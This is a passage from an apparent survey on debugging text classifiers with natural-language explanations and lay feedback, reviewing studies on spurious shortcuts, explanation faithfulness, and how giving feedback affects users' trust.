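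Part of that gain may arise because a misplaced explanation still fits the label. If explanations of entailment tend to use similar phrases, an explanation written for another pair can still help the model recognise entailment.

Ludan and colleagues also tried to reduce how much people had to write. They gave GPT-3 ten human-written explanations and had it write the rest, showing it the correct label each time. As GPT-3 worked through the training set, its earlier explanations could serve as examples for later ones. Models trained on this mixture gained 8.3 points on claims and 10.1 on entailment, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for models trained only on human-written explanations.

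This makes the method much cheaper, but people contribute very little beyond the labels. The explanations may also contain the faults of the model that wrote them. Ludan and colleagues caution that they did not test the method against harmful social biases, such as gender or racial bias.

### Shortcuts that were already in the data

*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) studies shortcuts that occur naturally in two existing datasets, covering entailment and multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The models were two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters.

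These models wrote the label before the explanation, an order that earlier research had found to give more accurate labels. Each training example appeared twice, once with only its label and once with both the label and an explanation. In early trials this worked better than using only the version with the explanation, perhaps because the models were otherwise learning too much about how to write explanations.

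Ross and colleagues looked for words that occurred unusually often with one label. In the entailment data, "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction, and "outdoors" with entailment. They then collected hard test examples, in which such words appeared with a different label. They also used sentence pairs from HANS, which expose the word-overlap shortcut, and pairs that people had edited to change the correct label.

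The table shows results for the larger BART with 1,000 training pairs, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from training on labels alone. The shuffled explanations belong to other texts.

| Test pairs | Accuracy, labels only | Real explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Edited by people | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
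| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Misleading hypothesis | 73.7% | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Misleading words | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

The gains were small, and the model's accuracy on HANS was still close to chance. Shuffled explanations made most scores worse, whereas misplaced explanations had helped GPT-3 a little.

When Ross and colleagues trained on larger sets of entailment pairs, up to 100,000, explanations lowered several robustness scores for most models. The larger BART was the main exception. Both versions of T5 did worse on HANS with explanations at every amount of data. For the multiple-choice questions, most changes on hard examples were about as small as the variation between runs, and the losses again tended to appear with the most data, about 7,600 questions.

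The effect also depended on the kind of explanation. With 1,000 multiple-choice questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised the larger BART's accuracy on hard examples by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and combining the two kinds lowered it by 1.7. This might matter for debugging, where people often say what the model should ignore, such as a header word. However, those explanations rule out a shortcut rather than a wrong answer, and neither study tested them.

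### Why the two studies disagree

Model size explains much of the disagreement. Ross and colleagues used only models smaller than the smallest one that improved in the experiments with planted cues. Ludan and colleagues found large losses at similar sizes. Ross and colleagues got better results with 1,000 examples, possibly because their models also trained on plain labels and wrote the label first. Both studies generally found that larger models within a family benefited more.

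The strength of the shortcut also matters. Ludan and colleagues varied the correlation between the similarity-group cue and the label in the entailment task, and found that explanations began to help only when the correlation exceeded about 0.8.

Few natural shortcuts are that strong. If a share $c$ of the texts contain a shortcut, a share $q$ of those have the associated label, and the two labels are equally common, the correlation is

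$$\varphi = (2q - 1)\sqrt{\frac{c}{1-c}}.$$

The planted cues appeared in half of the texts, always with the same label, so $\varphi$ was 1. For the newsgroup word "posting", with $c = 0.22$ and $q = 0.99$, $\varphi$ is about 0.52. For "movie" in the altered film reviews, with $c$ below 0.033 and $q = 1$, it is less than 0.19. If the threshold of 0.8 applied generally, explanations would not help with either word. But the threshold comes from one cue, one task and one model. A header also contains several words that hint at the label, and together they may predict it better than "posting" does.

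The amount of data can't explain the disagreement by itself, because it had opposite effects in the two studies. With planted cues, more data made explanations more useful. Ludan and colleagues repeated the tests for two of the cues with 4,000 examples instead of 1,000, on the tasks of choosing the sensible sentence and recognising offensive posts. The models with explanations went from 1.0 point behind to 8.4 points ahead.

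A likely reason is that a perfect cue has no exceptions, so each new example strengthens the shortcut. Natural data includes some examples that break the pattern, such as a pair with "sleeping" that isn't a contradiction. A model trained only on labels can learn from these, and a larger dataset contains more of them, so explanations add less.

The order of label and explanation might also contribute, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. A direct test would be to train the same models in both orders, with cues of several strengths and up to 100,000 examples.

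### Evaluations from 2025

More recent work used larger open models. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 18 tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 examples per task, and the researchers kept only the explanations that led to the correct answer. Llama 2 wrote its explanation before its answer. At test time it answered each question ten times, and the researchers took the most common answer.

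Explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy in deciding whether two Quora questions meant the same thing fell by 9.2 points, or by 4.7 after a search for better training settings. Accuracy hardly changed on one of the sentiment tasks.

The same pattern of gains and losses appeared with three other models. Explanations written by two stronger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, didn't remove the losses. Explanations tended to help most on hard tasks, so a simple sentiment classifier may be a poor candidate for this defence.

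These are ordinary accuracy scores, so they don't show whether the models relied on shortcuts. A drop in accuracy on familiar text could even be a good sign, as it was for the cleaned newsgroup classifier. Here, though, the explanations themselves seem to have caused many of the errors. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 examples that the model trained on labels got right and the one trained with explanations got wrong:

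| What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The explanation was illogical | 57% |
| The explanation missed the point of the task | 18% |
| The explanation only repeated the question | 23% |
| The answer contradicted the explanation | 2% |

In one case, a news item said that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference. The model wrote a reasonable explanation, that the item was about a company's decisions, but this led to the wrong category, "business" instead of "science and technology".

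In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained 402 versions of T5 and 302 of OLMo (7 billion parameters), each on one of two datasets. One contained the entailment pairs with human explanations that the earlier studies also used, and the other contained claims to check against Wikipedia, with explanations by GPT-3. They then tested the models on text from new sources, using 19 other datasets that covered entailment, fact-checking and errors in machine-written summaries.

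Models trained on 128 examples per label did about as well on the new datasets as those trained on a full dataset. The choice of training dataset mattered more than the number of examples. With 128 examples per label, selected the same way, OLMo's average F1 was 63.2% after training on the claims and 55.7% after training on the entailment pairs. On HANS, the figures were 65.9% and 51.7%.

All 704 models learned to write explanations. Without models trained on the same examples with labels alone, the results can't show whether explanations helped on any of the 19 datasets. The results therefore don't support using a small number of explanations, even though Ross and colleagues also found most of their gains with little data.

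### Explanations in the prompt

A developer can also put examples with explanations in a model's prompt, without changing the model. Learning from examples in a prompt is called *in-context learning*, and *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (2023) adds explanations to those examples. This method needs only a handful of explanations, so a person could write new ones after discovering a shortcut.

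Ludan and colleagues tested explanations as a repair for GPT-3 models that had already learned a planted cue from entailment labels. They added ten examples without the cue to the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8% when the examples had only labels, and to 74.4% when they also had explanations. For the similarity-group cue, explanations lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8%. The models had learned to answer immediately, so having to write an explanation first may have made them less accurate.

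Examples without explanations therefore countered the shortcut better than examples with them. The test used one older model that had been trained on a strong cue, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would respond to the same prompt.

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt contains no explanations. Zhu and colleagues note that o1, an early OpenAI model of this kind, was strong mainly in mathematics and programming, which fits their own results. But doing well on hard mathematics problems isn't evidence that a model ignores an irrelevant cue in a classification task. The experiments with planted cues all used models that had learned to write short explanations, so their results may not carry over to long reasoning.

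### Whether the explanation reflects the decision

A model that writes sensible explanations may still choose its labels by a shortcut, so its explanations are risky evidence for someone looking for faults. The newsgroup classifier could describe a post's argument about miracles every time and never mention "posting", whether or not it relied on that word. Ludan and colleagues use the explanations in their study only to improve training, and do not claim that they reveal how the model decides.

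Yang and colleagues found that explanations can vary a lot in quality even when the labels are right. They chose 13 models with similarly high label scores on three of the new datasets and had people judge how well 1,560 of their explanations, all for correct predictions, justified the label. The models' averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and OLMo trained on the full set of entailment pairs had the lowest. A poor explanation for a correct label shows that the model could choose the label without being able to justify it well, but it doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

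Across all the models, those that predicted labels more accurately also tended to write better explanations. These models wrote the label before the explanation, so the correlation doesn't show that the labels depended on the explanations. More capable models may be better at both tasks.

When a model writes its explanation before its answer, it is easier to mistake agreement between them for evidence that the answer depends on the explanation. Of the 100 errors that Zhu and colleagues examined, only two had an answer that contradicted the explanation. But in 23, the explanation merely repeated the question, so it gave the model no reason to choose one answer over another. They also cut explanations short at different points and had the model answer from there. The probability of the final answer mostly fluctuated, then jumped at one point, although they had expected it to rise gradually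 as the reasoning progressed.

A developer can test more directly whether the label depends on the explanation by changing the explanation and leaving the text alone. Suppose the newsgroup classifier reads the Christian's post, writes that the author describes a church service, and chooses the label "Christianity". The developer replaces the explanation with one about doubting miracles and has the model choose again. If the label stays the same, the model is probably choosing it directly from the post. If it changes, the label depends on the explanation, but the word "posting" may still have influenced the explanation the model originally wrote. To check, the developer has to remove "posting" from the post and have the model write a new explanation. If the model gives the label before the explanation, replacing the explanation can't change the label.

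## Whether lay people correct the right things

Human debugging works only if people object to the right things. Good feedback passes three tests:

1. It names something the model uses.
2. That thing is irrelevant to the task.
3. Correcting it makes the model better on new text.

Removing a word can make a classifier worse even when the reader is right that the classifier uses it and that it is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the toy newsgroup classifier has also learned a score of −1.8 for "organization", another header word. On a new forum, every header contains both "posting" (2.0) and "organization", so their scores nearly cancel. An atheist's post with "evidence" scores 1.0, a Christian's post with "church" scores −1.3, and the classifier labels both correctly. A reader then strikes out "posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The atheist's post now scores −1.0, and the classifier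 labels it Christianity. Striking out both header words would have kept both labels correct, but the reader may have seen an explanation that listed only one.

By reading an explanation, a person can check only one of the three conditions, whether a word is relevant. They have to trust the explanation about what the model uses, and they can tell whether the correction helped only by testing the model on texts that played no part in it.

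### What people say about an email sorter

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) asked 13 students without a computer science background to improve a program that sorted an Enron employee's email into four folders. The students worked with pens and paper printouts, so no software limited what they could say. Each printout showed the predicted folder and explained the prediction with a rule, a list of keywords or another email that resembled the one being sorted.

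The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions:

| What they wanted to change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which words count | 53% | Use "changes" and "policy" as signs of company news |
| How much a word counts | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| How the program reads the text | 10% | Treat different forms of a word as the same word |
| Combinations of words | 5% | Recognise a first and last name together |
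| Relations between messages or people | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly the algorithm itself | 16% | Allow rules that contain "not" |

About 36% of the suggestions drew on common sense, such as the idea that the word "qualifications" belongs in a folder of job applications. Another 30% drew on knowledge of English, and 15% on knowledge of Enron, such as who its chairman was. The rest were mostly too vague to classify. Stumpf and colleagues judged that the program's two algorithms could use a little over half of the suggestions, namely those about words, weights and combinations that required only knowledge of English or common sense.

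Some objections were about the explanation rather than the model. One student complained that "points" was the only keyword, but the algorithm had used every word in the message, and the display showed only the strongest ones shared with a similar message. A program that acted on this complaint would correct a fault the model didn't have.

The students were better than the program at choosing folders. They overruled it on 28% of the messages, and in about four out of five of those cases they chose the folder that the original owner had used.

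### The same feedback, used in two ways

Stumpf and colleagues then tested whether the feedback improved a naive Bayes classifier that sorted mail into two of the folders. It trained on 50 messages, the students had commented on up to 11 more, and the test set had 371. They compared this classifier with one that learned only from the students' folder choices.

One version turned the comments into constraints, removing words that a student had rejected and making words that the student had recommended count strongly towards the chosen folder. On average, this lowered accuracy by 5% with feedback on keywords and by about 3% with feedback on similar messages. Students often recommended the most obvious words, which the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for the company news folder. Other constraints forced the classifier's parameters to worse values.

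The other version, user co-training, treated the student as a second classifier. It collected the words the student considered important for each folder and matched them against unsorted messages. It then added to the training set the messages that this word matcher and naive Bayes together sorted most confidently. With keyword feedback, accuracy rose for 11 of the 13 students, and the average gain was statistically significant. With feedback on similar messages, accuracy rose for 7 of 12, and the average gain was not significant. Ordinary co-training, without the students' words, slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the students' feedback.

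Whether feedback helps therefore depends on how the classifier is updated as well as on who gives the feedback. The study is small, though, and all the messages came from one person's mail, so it doesn't show whether the students' words would help with other people's mail.

### Barriers to fixing a learned program

In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) built a working email sorter and watched 11 pairs of students spend 40 minutes trying to fix it while talking to each other. A bar for each word showed how strongly the program associated it with a folder. Dragging a bar changed the program and immediately updated its predictions for the whole inbox, so the students could see what their corrections did, which paper printouts can't show.

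They looked for five kinds of barrier known from research on novice programmers. People may not know what they want the program to do (design), which part to change (selection), how several changes work together (coordination), how to operate a control (use) or why the result isn't what they expected (understanding). The questions users could ask the program, such as "Why did so many messages turn red?" and "Why can't I make this message go to Systems?", suggest how these barriers arise with email.

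Anyone might also drag a word bar the wrong way, because the classifier counted missing words as evidence and the right direction therefore depended on whether the message contained the word. If someone lowers the probability of "please" in the Systems folder from 0.6 to 0.3, the word's contribution to the probability of Systems is halved for a message that contains "please", but rises from 0.4 to 0.7 for a message without it. The students in the paper study had already found it confusing that the presence of some words made the classifier less certain.

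Kulesza and colleagues decided against user co-training for this program because it can set a weight quite different from the one the user chose, which would make it seem that the user's choice had been ignored. So although user co-training had done better with the students' feedback, it is hard to combine with a display that applies people's changes exactly.

### People correct what surprises them

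Ordinary active learning doesn't show people the model's current predictions. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), Ghai and colleagues showed people the model's prediction with a local explanation. They studied, among other questions, what feedback people naturally want to give in response. The data were tabular rather than text, so the results apply to text classifiers only by analogy.

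In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's summary of the findings, people usually commented on only the few features that differed most from their expectations. They were also bad at correcting explanations numerically, for example by adjusting weights, especially if they lacked expertise.

A person's silence about a word is therefore hard to interpret. If an explanation lists ten words and a person objects to two, they may have found the other eight acceptable or may not have considered them. A penalty that treats all eight as approved would train the model on approval the person never gave.

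Surprise is also an unreliable sign of a fault. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, probably because satisfied customers write "no problems". Someone who removes the word as irrelevant would be removing useful evidence. The opposite error, leaving a real fault uncorrected, is harder to notice. If a reader and a model both treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse, the highlighted name looks right to the reader, who doesn't correct it.

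### Local decision pitfalls

People usually correct the text in front of them, and a change that fixes that text can make the model worse overall. Suppose 25 newsgroup posts, 20 by Christians and five by atheists, each contain "church" (−1.5), "evidence" (0.8) and no other scored words. Every post scores −0.7, so the toy classifier labels them all Christian and gets 20 right. A reader sees one of the atheists' posts, an attack on the church, and reasonably objects that "church" is no sign of a Christian author there. Setting the score of "church" to zero raises every post's score to 0.8. The classifier now gets all five atheists' posts right, including the one the reader saw, but gets the other 20 wrong.

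Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested how common such losses are. They first asked 100 crowd workers whether 56 words would help a program judge film reviews. For each word, the workers saw ten short excerpts and two invented scores, one for a model with the word and one for a model without it. The answers fitted the formula

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.301 + 1.061\,\Delta S + 3.464\,|P| - 0.621\,\Delta S\,|P|,$$

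where $p$ is the probability that a worker calls the word relevant, $\Delta S$ is the reported gain from including it, and $|P|$ is how positive or negative the word is by itself, with both measures normalised. When $|P|$ is 1 and $\Delta S$ is 0, $p$ is 90%. With the values swapped, it is 44%. People relied much more on what they already thought of the word than on its reported effect.

The next experiment used real models. All 25 participants had taken a machine learning course or built models, so they were not lay people. Each received a classifier trained on 400 film reviews, with about 6,460 words and phrases as features, and decided whether to keep or remove each of the 56 most informative features. Before every decision, the program trained one model with the feature and one without it, and showed how both performed on a development set of 100 other reviews. After the last decision,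 it tested the final model on 2,500 reviews it had not used before.

| Average F1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, whose scores participants saw | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The clear improvement participants saw did not appear on other reviews. The drop on the test set was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that participants failed to improve the models, not that people make models worse on average. The two scores for a word typically differed by 0.04 to 0.05, which is four or five reviews in a set of 100. Differences that small can easily be due to chance, and someone who bases 56 decisions on them fits the model to those particular reviews.

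Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 sessions with different datasets, learning algorithms and ways of choosing words. Overall, the changes had no reliable effect. They helped slightly when 500 labelled texts were available for training and development, and hurt slightly with 5,000. People's knowledge of words is most useful when the model has little data to learn from. This fits the 2015 explanatory debugging study, in which word corrections helped a classifier that started with ten labelled messages.

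These experiments leave an important case open, because the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews and nobody had planted a shortcut. Removing a real shortcut can lower accuracy on familiar text, as it did for the newsgroup classifier, so such a repair would look like a failure in a test on film reviews alone.

### Prejudice and disagreement in marked words

The owner of an email folder can decide which emails belong in it, but nobody has that authority over what counts as offensive language. Even people who agree that a post is offensive may mark different words as the reason.

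Suppose three people mark a post that compares refugees to rabid foxes. One marks "refugees" and "foxes", another marks only "foxes", and the third marks "rabid" and "foxes". If a word needs two votes, only "foxes" remains, and the model learns to look for an animal. If one vote is enough, the model also learns from "rabid", but from "refugees" too. Kamp and colleagues' models mostly had higher F1 scores when one vote was enough, but F1 doesn't show whether the extra words made the models less fair to the groups named in the posts.

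The choice of threshold can hide a prejudice as well as an oversight. In the HateXplain post behind this example, annotators did mark "refugees". An annotator may mark a group's name because the attack makes no sense without its target, or because the annotator thinks badly of the group. Both reasons produce the same mark, so a penalty that aligns the model with it has the same effect in either case.

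More annotators help if their mistakes are independent. If each of three people wrongly marks a word 20% of the time, a majority does so only about 10% of the time. But when most people share a mistake, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong. For example, if 60% of the available annotators consider a group's name offensive in itself, a majority of three will mark it 65% of the time, and a majority of 11 will mark it 75% of the time.

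### How well the remedies work

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend combining feedback from several people and letting people check and change their feedback before it takes effect. Both suggestions are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Crowd workers often agree about an obvious fault, such as a header word, and a majority vote filters out careless answers. But a vote doesn't remove a mistake that the question leads everyone to make. In the hidden-feature experiment on abusive language, ten people judged each word cloud, and the crowd's choices still increased gender bias.

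Participants in Wu and colleagues' study previewed every change, which encouraged them to fit the model to the wrong reviews. A preview is more useful if it covers many texts and if a separate set, which the person never sees, is used to decide whether to keep the changes. Wu and colleagues criticise some interactive systems, including the one from 2015, for having no separate development set. They suggest methods that limit how much people can learn about a test set by consulting it repeatedly.

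Undoing a change is easy, but the person has to know which change to undo. Even for participants whose models ended up better, F1 rose and fell along the way, so a drop after one decision is weak evidence that the decision was wrong. The 2015 system had an undo button along with many other features, so its experiment can't isolate the button's effect.

How well experts review a classifier depends on what they know. The machine learning practitioners weighed words and scores almost exactly as the crowd workers did, though they agreed with one another more. When individual experts succeeded in disabling gendered features or rating training examples, someone already knew what the fault was. A doctor reviewing a medical classifier may do better than either group, but none of these experiments tested that.

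The comparison by Stumpf and colleagues supports a different remedy, which is to treat feedback as evidence that could be wrong. Given the same comments, the classifier did better when it weighed them against the rest of the mail than when it had to apply them as fixed constraints.

### What simulated feedback hides

Many experiments avoid these problems by simulating feedback. Raghavan, Madani and Jones report in *InterActive Feature Selection* that text classifiers could improve significantly if an oracle, which represents perfect feedback, pointed to the most predictive words. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that words chosen by actual users help less than an oracle's.

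Real users can give a model far fewer good corrections than a simulated user does, even when they are mostly right. Suppose ten explanations each highlight five irrelevant words. A perfect simulated user would make 50 correct objections, while a person who objects only to the two oddest words in each explanation would make 20. If one in five of those is mistaken, the model receives 16 good corrections and four bad ones. That error rate is the upper end of the range that Stumpf and colleagues quote from studies of end users debugging programs. Unlike simulated users, real users may also get tired, be interrupted, or object to the explanation instead of the model.

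Researchers can build some of these weaknesses into a simulation. Wu and colleagues based one of their simulated users on their human participants' decisions, so it weighed prior beliefs against scores as the participants had. But its beliefs about words came from a dictionary that rates "Oscar" as neutral, while most people would see the word as praise in a film review.

Ford and Keane (2025) and Naveed and colleagues (2026) studied real participants but didn't use their answers to change a classifier, so neither measured a corrected model. To find out whether lay feedback helps, researchers need to retrain the model on participants' feedback and test it on text from another source, with a comparison group whose members spend the same time labelling.

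## How giving feedback changes trust in the model

People's opinion of a model affects whether they keep correcting it. They may not bother if they have given up on it, or may stop too early if they think it has already improved. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how giving feedback affects trust. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found that people trusted a poor text classifier more if they could correct it (*No Explainability without Accountability*, 2020). Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found that people trusted an image system less after correcting it (*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, 2020).

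### What the ratings measure

Trust is a willingness to rely on a model, while perceived accuracy is a belief about how often it is right. Someone may notice many mistakes and still trust the model to do well once it has learned from them. Frustration and the expectation of improvement are distinct from both trust and perceived accuracy. Most of the ratings below show agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale.

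| | Smith-Renner and colleagues | Honeycutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I would trust this model to correctly categorize my boss's emails" | Average of three statements: it performs reliably, its outputs match a highly competent person's, and it is easy to follow |
| Perceived accuracy | The model can tell hockey emails from baseball emails | Estimated percentage correct, after each round |
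| Frustration | Using the model would be frustrating | Not measured |
| Improvement | How well the model would do on another set of emails | How much the system had changed during the session |

To measure trust, Smith-Renner and colleagues ask about future use, while Honeycutt and colleagues ask mostly about what the system does now.

### Explaining a poor model and a good one

Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people to imagine sorting their boss's email and to judge whether a naive Bayes classifier would help. They ran one experiment with a poor model, trained on 16 emails and 76.5% accurate, and another with a good model, trained on 200 emails and 94.4% accurate. Each experiment had 180 participants.

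Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. A third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words that should count and the sport they indicated. Everyone reviewed 20 emails. The poor model got five wrong and the good model got two wrong. The model didn't change during the session, but the researchers told people who gave feedback that the model would learn from it afterwards.

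The table shows the share who agreed, at least slightly, that using the model would frustrate them.

| Explanation | Feedback | Poor model | Good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | None | 73% | 23% |
| Shown | Labels | 62% | 27% |
| Shown | Words | 48% | 10% |
| Not shown | None | 50% | 7% |
| Not shown | Labels | 27% | 20% |
| Not shown | Words | 23% | 20% |

People were most frustrated when they saw explanations of the poor model but could not correct it. Their comments suggest that the highlighted words frustrated them simply by showing how bad the model was. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected this frustration because explanations reveal faults that people then want to fix. That would mean feedback helps more when people see explanations, but word feedback lowered the share of frustrated people by 25 points with explanations and 27 without, and the interaction between explanation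 and feedback was not significant. With the good model, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration.

Trust in the poor model also fell with explanations and rose with either kind of feedback. But people who gave word feedback rated its accuracy lower than people who gave none. People who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the good model less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback.

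A loss of trust can be a good sign when the explanation exposes a real fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a 2020 study by Schramowski and colleagues in which trust fell even though the predictions were correct, because the explanations showed that the model had reached them for the wrong reasons.

After the sessions, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback to the models and measured their accuracy. For each word a participant had suggested, they raised its weight by 20% for the chosen sport and lowered it by 20% for the other. If the weight is the word's probability in each class, one suggestion multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. The poor model's accuracy rose to an average of 86.2% with word feedback and 83.6% with corrected labels. The good model's accuracy rose to only 95.8% and 95.1%. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that nobody has shown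 why 20% works or whether another figure would work better. The form let participants suggest words but not reject them, so they had no direct way to remove a header word.

Of the people who gave the poor model no feedback, 47% still expected it to improve, compared with 59% of those who gave label feedback and 76% of those who gave word feedback. When shown an email that the model had misclassified earlier, 53% of the no-feedback group thought the model would now label it correctly. Only 13% of that group explained that the model had nothing to learn from. Some believed that such programs improve simply by running.

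### Correcting faces in photographs

Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 people photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, so they could control the mistakes. Over three rounds of 30 photographs each, accuracy either rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Every participant saw 18 mistakes in total.

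All participants said whether each result was correct. One group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so.

The group that made corrections trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. The size of this difference did not detectably depend on whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. People noticed the direction of the change, so they weren't simply overlooking improvement. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable, because it takes more work than the single click needed to confirm a correct result. But the groups also differed in what the researchers told them about updates and in how long they had to wait, so the experiment can't show which difference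 mattered.

The same researchers tried to separate these causes in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, published in July 2026. Its first experiment kept the face detector at 80% accuracy and independently varied whether people corrected the boxes and whether they were told that the system was learning. It reused the 2020 responses for two of the four conditions and had 107 participants in all.

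Hearing about updates made no detectable difference. Compared with people who only judged the system right or wrong, people who corrected boxes thought it had changed for the worse. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust or estimated accuracy, although the paper's abstract says that feedback lowered both. The evidence for those two effects still comes from the 2020 experiment.

### Repeating the experiment with text

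The paper's next experiment used a naive Bayes classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. To give people something to correct, the researchers trained it on only the first 70% of each book and reversed the evidence from "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted towards history. Each prediction came with the five words that contributed most to it.

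The 144 participants judged three rounds of 15 passages. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the label, and the third also chose and ranked a better list of words. All three groups rated how relevant the classifier's words were. The researchers told both feedback groups that the classifier was learning between rounds, but it never changed, and its accuracy was 80% in every round.

The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, relevance ratings or participants' estimates of the model's accuracy. But the accuracy estimates rose from each round to the next, even among people who gave no feedback and were not told about updates.

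All participants had seen the passages in the same order, so their estimates of the classifier's accuracy might have risen only because the later passages made it look better. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 94 computer science students and used every order of the three sets of passages equally often. The main results held, but the rise was weaker. Estimated accuracy was higher in the last round than in the first, but did not differ significantly between consecutive rounds. The round accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in the estimates, compared with 16.6% in the original experiment. The original order may have exaggerated the rise, though the change from crowd workers to students could also explain the difference.

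Feedback type again had no significant effect. The trust result warrants some caution because the reported degrees of freedom imply that the analysis included 104 people, the number before the researchers excluded ten for misjudging too many predictions. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the last round than in the first, although the explanations had not improved either.

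### Whether subjectivity explains the difference

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that correcting objective errors lowers trust because it draws attention to clear failures. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words in a passage are most relevant, so choosing words may feel like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. They acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment.

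The results from their own label-feedback group don't fit this account well. Whether a passage comes from a history textbook is as objective as whether a box contains a face, but correcting those labels didn't detectably lower trust. The results from Smith-Renner and colleagues fit even less well. Correcting which sport an email was about, an objective task, raised trust in the poor model, while naming important words, a more subjective task, lowered its perceived accuracy.

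Several other differences between the image and text experiments could matter:

- **Explanations.** The text classifier gave reasons, and the face detector only drew boxes. In a 2018 user study by Teso and Kersting, people saw the same examples and predictions with and without explanations, and the explanations changed whether they believed the model had learned the right rule.
- **Effort.** With photographs, the extra work came only when the system was wrong. With text, people could revise the words behind correct predictions too, so the work drew less attention to mistakes.
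- **The items themselves.** A missed face may be more glaring than a misfiled passage, and participants saw 18 mistakes in photographs but only nine in text. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, found that the rule for choosing which images people label significantly influenced their trust in the classifier.

The text experiments may also have been too small to detect the effect. In the 2020 experiment, giving feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 144 people in three groups would detect an effect of that size about two times in three, and one with 94 people a little less than half the time. The chance that both would miss it is about one in six. Finding no significant effect on text is therefore weak evidence that giving feedback on text classifiers does no harm to trust, and weaker evidence that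 subjectivity is the reason.

Question wording may explain part of the conflict between the 2020 studies. In both, some people who gave feedback thought less of the model's current accuracy. Smith-Renner and colleagues had also promised an update and then asked about future use, so their participants may have been expressing trust in the updated model they expected. A study that asked about the current and updated models separately could test this.

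### When a model only seems to improve

The false impression that the model has improved threatens debugging more directly than a loss of trust does. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* argues that people's confidence should grow as the model gets better, so that they know when to stop teaching it. In the text experiments, participants' confidence grew while the model stayed the same. Someone who relied on that confidence would stop correcting the model while it still had faults. The experiments didn't test whether people do this, because participants couldn't choose when to stop.

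In the toy newsgroup classifier, "host" replaces "posting" as a cue only after a reader has struck out "posting" and the classifier has retrained. A reader who thinks the classifier has already improved may not inspect its explanations again, and would then miss "host". The students' rising relevance ratings suggest another danger, that people become more accepting of the words they see. The ratings are averages over all the highlighted words, so they don't show whether people came to accept the three reversed words.

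People who lose trust in a model may abandon it even when they could fix its faults. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the evidence on feedback and trust inconclusive and suggest that developers or domain experts give the feedback where possible. One of their suggestions for cases where end users must give it is to collect corrections without telling users that the explanations come from the system they are using. This might preserve trust, but it would also keep users from learning about faults that should make them cautious.

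*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* warns that users may stop interacting with a system that disregards their feedback, and recommends showing them what effect it had.

People can't judge most repairs from the few texts they read. The good email classifier gained 1.4 points from word feedback, or one fewer mistake in about 70 emails. Someone who reads 15 texts per round would usually see no difference. A developer can instead measure the change on a large, separate set of labelled texts and tell people the result, even when nothing has improved.
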